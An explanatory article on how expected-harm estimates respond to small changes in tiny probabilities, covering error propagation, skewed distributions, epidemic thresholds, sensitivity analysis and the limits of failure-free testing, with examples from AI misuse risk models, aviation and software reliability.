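# How sensitive are expected-harm estimates to small changes in very small probabilities?

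## What is an expected-harm estimate made of?

An expected-harm estimate is a forecast of how much damage a hazard will do on average, usually stated in deaths per year. Engineers have long made such estimates for reactors, dikes and aircraft, and researchers now make them for the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI). The simplest kind is a product of three numbers:

expected harm = exposure × probability × severity

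Exposure is the number of people, uses or years over which the harm could occur. Probability is the chance of harm for one unit of that exposure, and severity is the size of the loss if the harm occurs. If 50 million people take a drug that kills one user in a million, the expected harm is 50 deaths. The units have to match, so a chance per flight goes with a number of flights, and a chance per year with a number of years. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an online engineering textbook, uses probabilities per year and losses in money, so its results are in euros per year.

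Many hazards can turn out in more than one way. The estimator then multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write this as

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

where E stands for each possible event in turn, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. In their worked example there is a 30% chance of losing 1,000 and a 70% chance of losing nothing, which makes an expected loss of 300. Nobody in that example ever loses 300. "Expected" here means the average over many repetitions, and the average may be a figure that no single repetition produces.

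Every number that goes into the calculation is a parameter, and most real estimates have more than three. The Delft textbook splits the risk of a flood into the chance of high water, the chance that a dike breaks when the water is high, and the deaths that follow a break. For AI misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the number of people or groups who might attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of an attempt, and the damage from a successful one. Splitting an estimate this way gives an expert smaller and more definite things to judge, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a model built from explicit steps will miss some routes to harm that an expert judging the whole might have allowed for.

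### Three ways to expect 1,000 deaths

Suppose each of a billion people has a one-in-a-million risk of dying from some cause this year, and the deaths are independent. Health scientists call a one-in-a-million chance of death from an activity a micromort, as *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) notes. A billion micromorts add up to 1,000 expected deaths, and the actual number has a more than 99% chance of falling between 900 and 1,100.

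Suppose there is a one-in-8-million chance this year of an event that kills all 8 billion people alive. The product is again 1,000 deaths, but the actual number of deaths from this cause will never be 1,000 in any year. It will almost surely be zero, and otherwise it will be 8 billion.

A risk of deliberate attack can give the same figure by a longer route. Let 100,000 people have the skill to release a dangerous pathogen, and let each have a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year. That makes 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. If an attack has a 10% chance of spreading, one spreads every thousand years or so, and if an attack that spreads kills a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. (These are round numbers, chosen for the arithmetic, and they ignore deaths from attacks that fail to spread.)

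| Hazard | Expected deaths a year | Chance of a year without deaths | Deaths in a year when it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate one-in-a-million risks to a billion people | 1,000 | effectively nil | about 1,000 |
| One-in-8-million chance of an event that kills everyone | 1,000 | 99.99999% | 8 billion |
| 100,000 potential attackers | 1,000 | 99.9% | usually 1 million |

In the billion-person case, the actual toll is likely to be close to the expected 1,000 because the risks are independent. If the danger were a shared ingredient that would poison either all billion people or none of them, each person would still run a one-in-a-million risk and the expected toll would still be 1,000, but the actual toll would likely be zero.

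Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor loss, which they thought were plainly different. They defined risk as the full answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Sorting the list by severity and adding up the probabilities from the worst scenario downwards gives a curve showing the chance of at least a given amount of damage. In one of their examples, a train carries spent nuclear fuel for 1,000 miles. The chance that an accident exposes at least one person to the smallest dose in their table is about 1 in 85,000, and the chance that at least 1,000 people receive a dose a million times larger is about 4 in a billion.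 An average over the whole table would not show that difference.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues point out that if a regulator simply multiplied the two and set a threshold, an extremely severe but very improbable harm could count as minimal risk. They argue that severity in fact comes first under the Act, since it prohibits some practices regardless of how probable the harm is.

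A single number is still useful because expected tolls from different hazards can be added, whether or not the hazards are connected, and an official with a limited budget can compare the sum with the cost of a precaution. Kaplan and Garrick themselves showed how to reduce a risk curve to one figure for comparing options, but warned that doing so loses much information.

### Harm from one use and harm from any use

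A probability is the probability of some event, and choosing a different event can change the number by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. It may mean that rain fell at some point on 40% of similar days in the past, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case rain by nightfall is close to certain.

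They draw the same distinction for AI, between the event that a particular interaction causes harm and the event that some interaction causes harm during the year. The chance of harm is usually low for a single interaction and much higher for a year of interactions, because it accumulates over users and time.

To put numbers on this, let the chance of harm from one use be p, and let there be N uses, each independent of the rest. One use passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and all N do so with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore

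probability of at least one harmful use = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the chance of harm per use (p) is one in ten million and the number of uses (N) is ten million, the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. With a million uses it is 9.5%, and with 100 million it is above 99.99%. A company whose product is used ten million times could therefore truthfully report a 0.00001% chance of harm per use or a 63% chance of harm across all uses.

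Multiplying p by N gives the expected number of harmful uses, which is exactly one when p is one in ten million and N is ten million. This is consistent with the 63% chance of at least one harmful use, which consists of a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The remaining 37% is the chance of none. Multiplying the 63% by the severity of a single harmful use would understate the expected harm by more than a third, because it counts years with several harmful uses as if they had only one. This error is small when N times p is far below one, since two harmful uses in the same year are then very unlikely, and that is probably why it is easy to make.

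A failure that is extremely rare for one aircraft can be much more frequent across a large fleet. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this limit to one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft-years. At that rate, a fleet with 10,000 aircraft in the air at all times would average one catastrophic event every eleven years or so.

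Either description works for expected harm, as long as the probability, exposure and severity all refer to the same event. Problems arise when someone may choose the event and report only the probability. The AI Act leaves part of the risk assessment to the companies that build or use a system, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation that suits it. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

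### Observed frequency and degree of belief

The word "probability" covers more than one kind of quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three concepts: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in it, and a physical tendency in the world, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay (a chance of roughly 0.0004 in a year). For estimates of harm, the most useful division is an older one from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief.

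A degree of belief can be defined exactly. Kaplan and Garrick do this with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Believing something with probability 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces another definition to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in which a person's degree of belief is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

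Both methods become awkward for very small numbers. The basket would need ten million coupons to express a belief of one in ten million. A bet on such an event with a prize of $1,000 would be fairly priced at a hundredth of a cent, and no coin is small enough to price it differently from a bet on something impossible. The encyclopedia makes a similar point: if the prize can be divided into only 100 parts, bets cannot distinguish a contradiction from eight heads in a row.

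The three ways of expecting 1,000 deaths also differ in whether their probabilities are frequencies or degrees of belief. If doctors can identify the cause of death, the one-in-a-million risk to a billion people is a frequency that statisticians can count. The chance of an event that kills everyone can only be a degree of belief, because nobody would survive to record it. The attack estimate mixes the two. The figure of 100,000 trained people might come from a census, but the chance that one of them attacks is mostly a matter of judgement.

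The estimate can depend entirely on which concept of probability is used. Suppose a harm has never appeared in the data. Gasiola and colleagues explain that, on one frequentist view, its probability is zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution held before seeing the data, and arrives at a probability above zero. A probability of zero makes the expected harm zero, whatever the exposure and severity, so a company that took this frequentist view would have a reason to collect as little data as possible.

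### Uncertainty about the world and about a parameter

*The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which no experiment or analysis can reduce, from epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge can reduce. It uses the example of a coin toss. If the coin is known to be fair, how it will land is uncertain, and studying the coin won't help. If the coin may be bent, its chance of landing heads is also uncertain, but a few hundred tosses would reduce that uncertainty a great deal. In an estimate of harm, the aleatoric uncertainty is about what happens by chance in a particular year, and the epistemic uncertainty is about the parameters.

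Kaplan and Garrick handle the two together by placing a probability distribution over the unknown frequency. A person can give one number for the chance that the next toss of a coin will come up heads. If they are asked what share of 10,000 tosses will come up heads, they have to answer with a curve that shows how strongly they believe in each possible share. The single number is the mean of this curve, so the curve contains more information than the number.

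Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI system with ten million uses a year is harmless and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that causes harm once in a million uses. The average rate of harm is still one in ten million, and the expected number of harmful uses is still one. But the chance of any harm during the year is about 10%, compared with 63% when the rate is known to be one in ten million, and if harm does occur, there will be about ten harmful uses. Expected harm is the same in both cases because it depends only on the average. The difference matters to an assessor deciding whether to test the system further, because testing might find the flaw if there is one.

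The distinction also affects how to read the ranges published with estimates. Murray and colleagues run a simulation that draws a value for every parameter from the experts' distributions, calculates the result, and repeats. The spread of results reflects uncertainty about the parameters, not chance variation from year to year. For the attack example, an estimator might give a 90% credible interval of 100 to 10,000 deaths a year, meaning they believe there is a 90% probability that the true expected toll is in that range. Next year's deaths will almost certainly be zero, which is outside the interval, because the interval is for the expected toll rather than the toll in a particular year.

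Very little doubt about the probability is enough to produce an interval that wide. Raising each person's yearly chance of attacking from one in ten million to one in a million raises the expected toll from 1,000 deaths to 10,000, and lowering it to one in a hundred million reduces the toll to 100. Among 100,000 people, the highest of these three chances means an average of one attack every ten years, the middle one every hundred years and the lowest every thousand years, so a decade without an attack would rule out none of them. Why do changes that nobody could observe alter the expected toll so much, and how much does this matter to someone who has to act on the estimate?

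## Why does a small change in a tiny probability move the predicted toll so much?

If a probability triples, so does any toll that comes from multiplying it by other numbers, and a very small probability can triple without moving by an amount that anyone would notice. The usual measure of this response is elasticity, the percentage change in a result for a one per cent change in one input. Write expected harm as H = N × p × s, with N for exposure, p for probability and s for severity. For small changes,

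dH/H = dN/N + dp/p + ds/s

so a 1% change in any one input changes H by 1%, and every elasticity is exactly one. The size of p makes no difference. Doubling p doubles the toll whether p starts at 1 in 10 or at 1 in 10 million.

A change in a tiny p is hard to notice because it is so small in absolute terms. If the billion people in the earlier example each run a risk of three in a million rather than one, the expected toll is 3,000 deaths instead of 1,000. The extra 2,000 deaths come from a difference of 0.0002 percentage points, and a report that rounded percentages to two decimal places would print both risks as 0.00%. Adding the same 0.0002 points to a probability of 10% would also add 2,000 deaths, but the expected toll would already be 100 million, so rounding would hide the increase.

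Engineers often work with the chance that nothing goes wrong, which makes the same estimate look far more sensitive. Let r be the chance that a person survives, here 99.9999%. Since p is 1 − r, the elasticity of the toll with respect to r is −r/(1 − r), or about minus one million. If r falls to 99.9997%, a relative change of two parts in a million, the toll triples. Sensitivity can correctly be measured with respect to either p or r, so calling an estimate "extremely sensitive" means little unless the reader knows which one the author treats as the input.

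Elasticity can also be below one. If an official adds up the expected deaths from several hazards, and attacks account for 1,000 of the 10,000, a 1% rise in the chance of an attack raises the total by only 0.1%. In the example of ten million uses, where the chance of at least one harmful use is 63%, a 1% rise in the chance of harm per use raises that 63% chance by about 0.6%. With 100 million uses, at least one harmful use is already almost certain, so the same rise barely changes the chance of one, although the expected number of harmful uses still rises by 1%.

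### How errors in several inputs combine

Most estimates have several uncertain inputs. In the attack example, the one-in-ten-million chance that a trained person releases a pathogen can be split into the chance that they try and the chance that they manage it. The estimate then has five inputs:

100,000 people × 1 in 1,000,000 who tries in a year × 1 in 10 who succeeds × 1 in 10 releases that spreads × 1,000,000 deaths = 1,000 deaths a year

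Suppose an analyst's 90% credible interval for each input runs from a third of the central value to three times that value. Multiplying the five low values gives 4 deaths a year, and multiplying the five high values gives 243,000, because 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 is 243. But if the errors are independent, some inputs will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which lets us calculate how much the errors cancel. When independent errors add, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add too, so the spread of the sum of equal errors grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With five inputs, the spread is √5, or about 2.24, times the spread of one. If the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, the 90% interval for the product therefore extends by a factor of 3^2.24, or about 12, in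 either direction. The interval is 86 to 11,700 deaths a year, and the chance that the true value is 243,000 or more is about one in 8,500.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. An analyst who overrates attackers' skill will probably overrate both their chance of success and the chance that their pathogen spreads. The inputs may also be linked in reality, since more people might attempt an attack if success became more likely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method for AI misuse does not measure the covariance (the tendency to vary together) between the chance of success and the number of attackers. They do allow for experts who are consistently pessimistic or optimistic, because each run of their simulation takes all its inputs from a single expert and so keeps that person's high estimates together.

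If the logarithms of the five inputs have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the factor of 12 becomes 27. It rises to 70 at a correlation of 0.5, and to the full 243 at a correlation of 1, where all the inputs err together.

Correlation changes the average as well as the range. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article that accompanies an interactive risk model, gives the relevant identity:

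E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Suppose the number of attempts a year is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The averages are 0.1 and 10%, as before. If the two are independent, the expected toll is still 1,000. If their high values always occur together, it is 1,810, and if a high value of one always occurs with a low value of the other, it is 190. Using only the averages gives 1,000 in all three cases. The article acknowledges that the covariances between its inputs are probably not zero and that its model leaves them out.

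### Why the expected toll exceeds the best guess

When an estimate could be too high or too low by the same factor, the high possibilities raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. For example, if an analyst thinks 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths are equally likely, the middle value is 1,000 but the average is 3,700.

The standard model for such a quantity is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. Its median is the value that the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, and its mean is

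mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, σ is 2.30 and the mean is about 14 times the median. A best guess of 1,000 deaths a year then goes with an expected toll of 14,000, and the analyst believes there is only a one-in-eight chance that the true figure is that high. About half of the 14,000 comes from the top 1% of the distribution, where the toll is more than 200 times the median.

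An estimate of expected deaths therefore depends on how uncertain its author is. With a standard deviation of a factor of 3, the same best guess of 1,000 gives a mean of about 1,800. Two analysts can agree on the best guess for every input and still publish expected tolls that differ by a factor of eight, because one is less certain than the other. The gap widens further if severity is itself heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the average.

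In the five-input example the round numbers were medians, so 1,000 is the median toll. The mean is about 3,050 if the inputs are independent, and it grows quickly with correlation:

| Correlation between the logarithms of the inputs | 90% interval for deaths a year | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 to 11,700 | 3,050 |
| 0.2 | 37 to 27,000 | 7,400 |
| 0.5 | 14 to 70,000 | 28,000 |
| 1 | 4 to 243,000 | 264,000 |

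The last mean should not be taken literally, because nearly half of it comes from cases in which the two one-in-ten chances have risen above 100%, which is impossible. The lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so an estimate whose mean depends on the distribution's far tail may depend on impossible values.

Published estimates can be skewed enough for this to matter. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine security experts about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The mean of the resulting distribution of annual losses was above the 75th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, that happens when a standard deviation exceeds a factor of about four. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which,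 unlike those quantities, can't exceed one.

That limit on probabilities can make the median fall as uncertainty grows. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* multiplies six probabilities from Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might seize power, which gives a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. The article then replaces each probability with a distribution and steadily widens the distributions, keeping each median fixed. The median of the product drops to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moves. A reader who looked only at the median would conclude that greater uncertainty lowers the risk.

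The article calls this an illusion, at least for decisions based on expected value, because those depend on the mean. It also notes that the illusion reverses if the argument instead assumes that catastrophe will happen unless people solve six problems. More uncertainty about each solution then raises the median risk. But the article's claim that the median of a product falls whatever the shape of the distributions is too strong. With lognormal inputs and fixed medians, the median of the product stays the same and the mean rises. The effect of greater uncertainty depends on the shape of the distributions and on which summary statistic of each input is held fixed.

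The median is the right figure for judging whether the true rate is more likely above or below some value. But expected harm is an average, so an author who multiplies best guesses and calls the product "expected deaths" will usually understate it if those guesses are medians of skewed quantities. The same choice between mean and median arises when combining several forecasters' answers.

### When a small change decides whether an epidemic happens

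So far, the elasticity has been above one only in the engineer's version, where the input was a survival rate. The predicted toll of an epidemic can be much more sensitive to its inputs. Let R be the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is yet immune. R depends on how many contacts people have and on the chance that a contact passes on the disease, so a small error in that chance causes a small error in R.

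*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives the size of an epidemic in a few steps. Let z be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. Each infected person transmits it R times on average, so the average member of the population receives R × z transmissions. In a large population that mixes freely, the chance of receiving none is exp(−Rz). That chance must equal the share who escape infection, which is 1 − z. Hence

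z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

There is no neat formula for z, but a calculator can find it by starting with z = 1 and putting each answer back into the right-hand side until it settles. As the survey *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) explains, R = 1 is the threshold above which a positive share of the population is infected. Just above it, z climbs steeply:

| R | Share infected | Elasticity of that share with respect to R |
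|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2% | 100 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 9.7 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.7 |

Differentiating the equation gives an elasticity of R(1 − z)/(1 − R(1 − z)). In a city of 10 million people, a disease that kills one in every 1,000 it infects would cause about 1,760 deaths if R is 1.1 and about 3,140 if R is 1.2, so a 9% increase in R raises the toll by 78%. When R is 2, most people catch the disease anyway, so a 1% increase in R raises deaths by less than 1%.

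These figures assume that the epidemic takes off. A single infected traveller may recover before infecting anyone, so Wu and Fu (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty*, multiply the share infected by the chance of a large outbreak. In their approximation, if nobody is vaccinated, that chance satisfies the same equation as z, so it is also 18% when R is 1.1 and 31% when R is 1.2. Raising R from 1.1 to 1.2 therefore increases both the chance of a large outbreak and the share infected, and the expected number of deaths from one traveller arriving in the city rises from about 310 to about 980. The elasticity at an R of 1.1 is nearly 20.

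The expected toll is less sensitive to a small change in R when a forecaster isn't sure which side of the threshold R is on than when R is known to be just above it. Wu and Fu found in simulations that averaging over plausible values of the parameters made expected infections less sensitive to vaccination and to the rate of contact. Suppose R is equally likely to be 0.8, 1.1 or 1.4. At 0.8 there is no large epidemic, and a 1% increase in R doesn't cause one. At 1.4 the share infected rises less steeply with R than it does at 1.1. If the epidemic takes off whenever R is above 1, the average share infected is 23%, and its elasticity is about 4, compared with 9.7 when R is known to be 1.1.

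*Positive feedback loops exacerbate the influence of superspreaders in disease transmission* notes that the equation still works when a fixed share of people are superspreaders, who infect many more people than others do. But when superspreading involves a positive feedback loop, the epidemic is larger than the equation predicts.

### How to find out which input matters

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two analyses that modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain a prediction is, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs are responsible for that uncertainty. An elasticity alone can do neither, because it doesn't account for how uncertain the input is. In the attack example every elasticity is one, but an input taken from a reliable census would add almost nothing to the uncertainty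 in the predicted toll.

The most common method is to move one input at a time from its low value to its high value while keeping the other four at their central values. In the example, each input moves the toll from 333 to 3,000. The analyst learns that the five inputs matter equally, but might also conclude that the toll is between 333 and 3,000, when the 90% interval is 86 to 11,700.

Saltelli and colleagues object that changing one input at a time leaves most combinations of inputs untried. If the possible combinations fill a cube, or its equivalent in more dimensions, this method never gets outside the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere occupies 16% of the space with five inputs and 0.25% with ten.

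This objection is weaker for a pure product than the percentages suggest. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, an analyst who knows the effect of each input can multiply those effects to find the effect of any combination. Multiplying fails when inputs interact in some other way. Suppose a disease has an R of 0.8. Raising the number of contacts by 20% brings R to 0.96, and so does raising the chance of transmission by 20%. Neither change causes a large epidemic, so an analyst who varied one input at a time would conclude that neither matters. Both changes together bring R to 1.15, and an epidemic that takes off then infects a quarter of the population.

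*Estimating the impact of interventions against COVID-19* includes a sensitivity analysis for Luxembourg. It raised and lowered a baseline transmission probability of 0.00035 by half, and separately varied a parameter that controls how many infections cause no symptoms. Predicted deaths after 129 days were not highly sensitive to either change. This is evidence about small errors near the baseline, but it doesn't rule out a large effect if both parameters are wrong.

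Monte Carlo simulation, the method that Murray and colleagues use, varies all the inputs at once. In the five-input example, perhaps 100,000 draws would give a median near 1,000, a mean near 3,050 and a 6% chance that the true expected toll is above 10,000 a year. The analyst has to specify how the inputs are correlated, and if the simulation draws them independently, its results can't reveal a correlation between them. The simulation also needs enough draws. When half of the mean comes from the top 1% of the distribution, 100 draws will contain about one value from that region, or none, and the calculated mean will vary widely from run to run.

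Variance-based analysis divides up the variance of the simulated tolls to show which inputs produced the spread, which a list of the tolls alone doesn't reveal. The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned its true value. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes the total-order index as the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the true values of all the other inputs. The two indices differ when inputs interact.

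On a logarithmic scale, the five inputs in the example don't interact, and each accounts for 20% of the variance. If the analyst knows the chance that a person makes an attempt only to within a factor of 10, and the other four inputs still to within a factor of 3, that chance accounts for 52% of the variance and the interval for the toll extends by a factor of 24 either way. Learning the chance of an attempt exactly would reduce that factor to 9, compared with 20 for learning any one of the other inputs exactly. An agency with money for only one study would therefore do best to study the chance of an attempt.

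The same calculation gives very different results when applied to deaths rather than to their logarithm. With all five inputs known to within a factor of 3, each has a first-order index of only 7% and a total-order index of 40%. Most of the variance comes from rare cases in which several inputs are high together, so learning the value of one input removes little of the variance. *sensobol* (2021), which describes software for calculating these indices, lists highly skewed results among the cases where variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty. The logarithmic version is usually easier to interpret for estimates that span several orders of magnitude, but the rare high cases still matter for a decision that depends on the mean.

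Murray, Quarks and colleagues compared the whole distribution of losses with the distribution that remains once one input is fixed, a measure that doesn't rely on variance. They grouped the inputs of their nine cyberattack models into number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage, and found that no single group explained the spread in losses. More research on only one group would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

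Large models can behave quite differently. Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) describes a study by Wouter Edeling and colleagues of CovidSim, an epidemic model with 940 inputs. Half of the variation in its results came from three inputs: the latency period of the disease, the delay before an infected person isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing. Identifying the most influential inputs in a model this large takes a lot of computing. According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), the standard design needs N(p + 2) runs of a model, where p here is the number of inputs and N is the sample size. With a sample of 1,000, the attack example would need 7,000 runs, which a laptop finishes in an instant, while a model with 940 inputs would need 942,000.

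Every method that uses distributions also depends on the ranges the analyst chose. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) shows that variance-based indices can change when the assumed distributions change, though the ranking of the inputs may stay the same. Saltelli and colleagues cite a warning from the economist Edward Leamer that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs when the honest range of results is embarrassingly wide. In an estimate built from lognormal inputs, narrowing the ranges makes the forecast look more precise and also lowers the expected toll. Narrowing each of the five independent inputs from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2 would cut the mean from 3,050 deaths a year to about 1,560, with every best guess unchanged.

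## What can tests or records with few or no events tell us about a rare one?

An analyst can measure a failure rate, instead of guessing a range for it, by running the system many times and counting the failures. If failures are rare, the count will usually be zero. A count of zero rules out high rates but not low ones, and a short calculation gives the boundary between them.

Suppose each of n independent tests has a chance p of failing. All of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run of tests would happen only 5% of the time:

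(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p is small the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 3 in 10,000, and a system that failed at that rate would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and the number of failures rises to 460,000. To show with 95% confidence that a billion uses will produce no more than three failures on average, a tester needs about a billion clean tests.

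The bound doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. A statement like that needs a prior. Nor is 300,000 a forecast, since much lower rates would also explain a clean run, and explain it better:

| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests all pass | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
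| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 100 |

Expected failures differ by a factor of ten between the last two rows, but the chance of a clean run differs by less than one percentage point. Ten thousand tests without a failure are therefore good evidence against a rate of 3 in 10,000, but almost no evidence about whether the rate is one in a million or one in 10 million.

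A single failure leaves a lot of uncertainty too. If one test in 10,000 fails, the observed rate implies 100,000 failures in a billion uses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2,500 to about 560,000.

### How the prior decides the answer

A Bayesian analyst can turn a clean run into a single expected number of failures, but has to choose a prior first. The usual choice for an unknown probability is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). After k failures in n tests, the average of the updated distribution is

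(a + k) / (a + b + n)

If k is zero and n is large, this is roughly a/n, so the numerator comes entirely from the prior's first parameter, a. That parameter acts like a number of failures the analyst had counted before the tests began.

| Prior | Expected failures in a billion uses after 10,000 clean tests | The same if one test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50,000 | 150,000 |
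| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1,000 | 101,000 |

Under the uniform prior, a rate between 50% and 51% is as probable before testing as a rate below 1%, which is a strange assumption about a product designed to be safe. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near zero and near one. Analysts use it because it gives consistent answers whether they work with the probability itself or, for example, its logarithm. Under the Beta(0.01, 1) prior, there is already an 81% probability before any test that the rate is below one in a billion.

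Given identical results, three analysts with these priors would publish expected tolls up to a hundred times apart. Even after 100,000 clean tests, their estimates would be 10,000, 5,000 and 100, the same hundredfold range. A single failure would reduce the range to a factor of two, and with 100 failures in 10,000 tests the three estimates would agree to within about 1%.

The choice of prior also affects the typical failure rate. Under Beta(0.01, 1), a run of 10,000 without a failure leaves about a 4% chance that the rate is above one in a million, and nearly all of the 1,000 expected failures come from that 4%. The median rate is so low that it would never produce a failure in practice.

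*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example of how little a feasible test can add to a prior. An assessor wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The assessor essentially has to believe this before the test. In the simplest version of the paper's formula, even odds on 999,000 hours before the test become even odds on a million hours after it.

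Such a belief would need its own evidence, and an obvious source is the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded n times out of n. With a uniform prior, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short, and they thought even this was optimistic because the next project is never quite like the previous ones. An expected toll calculated after a run with no failures therefore mostly reflects the prior, so readers need to know which prior the analyst chose and why.

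### When clean tests say less than they seem to

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions for a chatbot and rewords each of them 100 times. If the rewordings of a question all pass or all fail together, the tester has only 100 independent tests, not 10,000. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100, which raises the upper bound on failures in a billion uses from 300,000 to 30 million.

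The tests also have to resemble actual use. Suppose one use in 1,000 is of a kind the tester never thought of, and 1% of those uses fail. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, or 10,000 failures in a billion uses, but the tests will show no failures however many the tester runs. Littlewood and Strigini observed that operating systems were much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one setting from tests in another. Deliberate misuse makes the problem worse, since an attacker looks for inputs that cause failures.

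Finally, a person or program has to notice each failure. If a checker misses half of them, the true bound after a clean run is 6/n. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought this kind of doubt had become more important. Cheap computing had made it feasible to simulate very long tests, so confidence depended more on whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program judging the outputs could be trusted.

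### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced these limits when aircraft began to depend on software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

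Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result using Bayesian reasoning. If an assessor starts with a particular prior representing ignorance about the failure rate, and a program then runs for a time t without failing, it has a 50% chance of surviving another t. To give a program a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours, the assessor would therefore need to see it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

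Fixing faults as they appear doesn't much shorten the testing needed to show that failures are rare. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between its 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

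Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each fails once in a million runs, independently, two fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, estimated without testing for that long. But the estimate depends entirely on independence. Butler and Finelli showed that without it, the same three programs could have a chance of failure anywhere from zero to about 1% an hour. They also cited an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict.

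Testing directly for independence can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli supposed that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no shared failure, and the engineers would conclude that the system was about a thousand times safer than it was.

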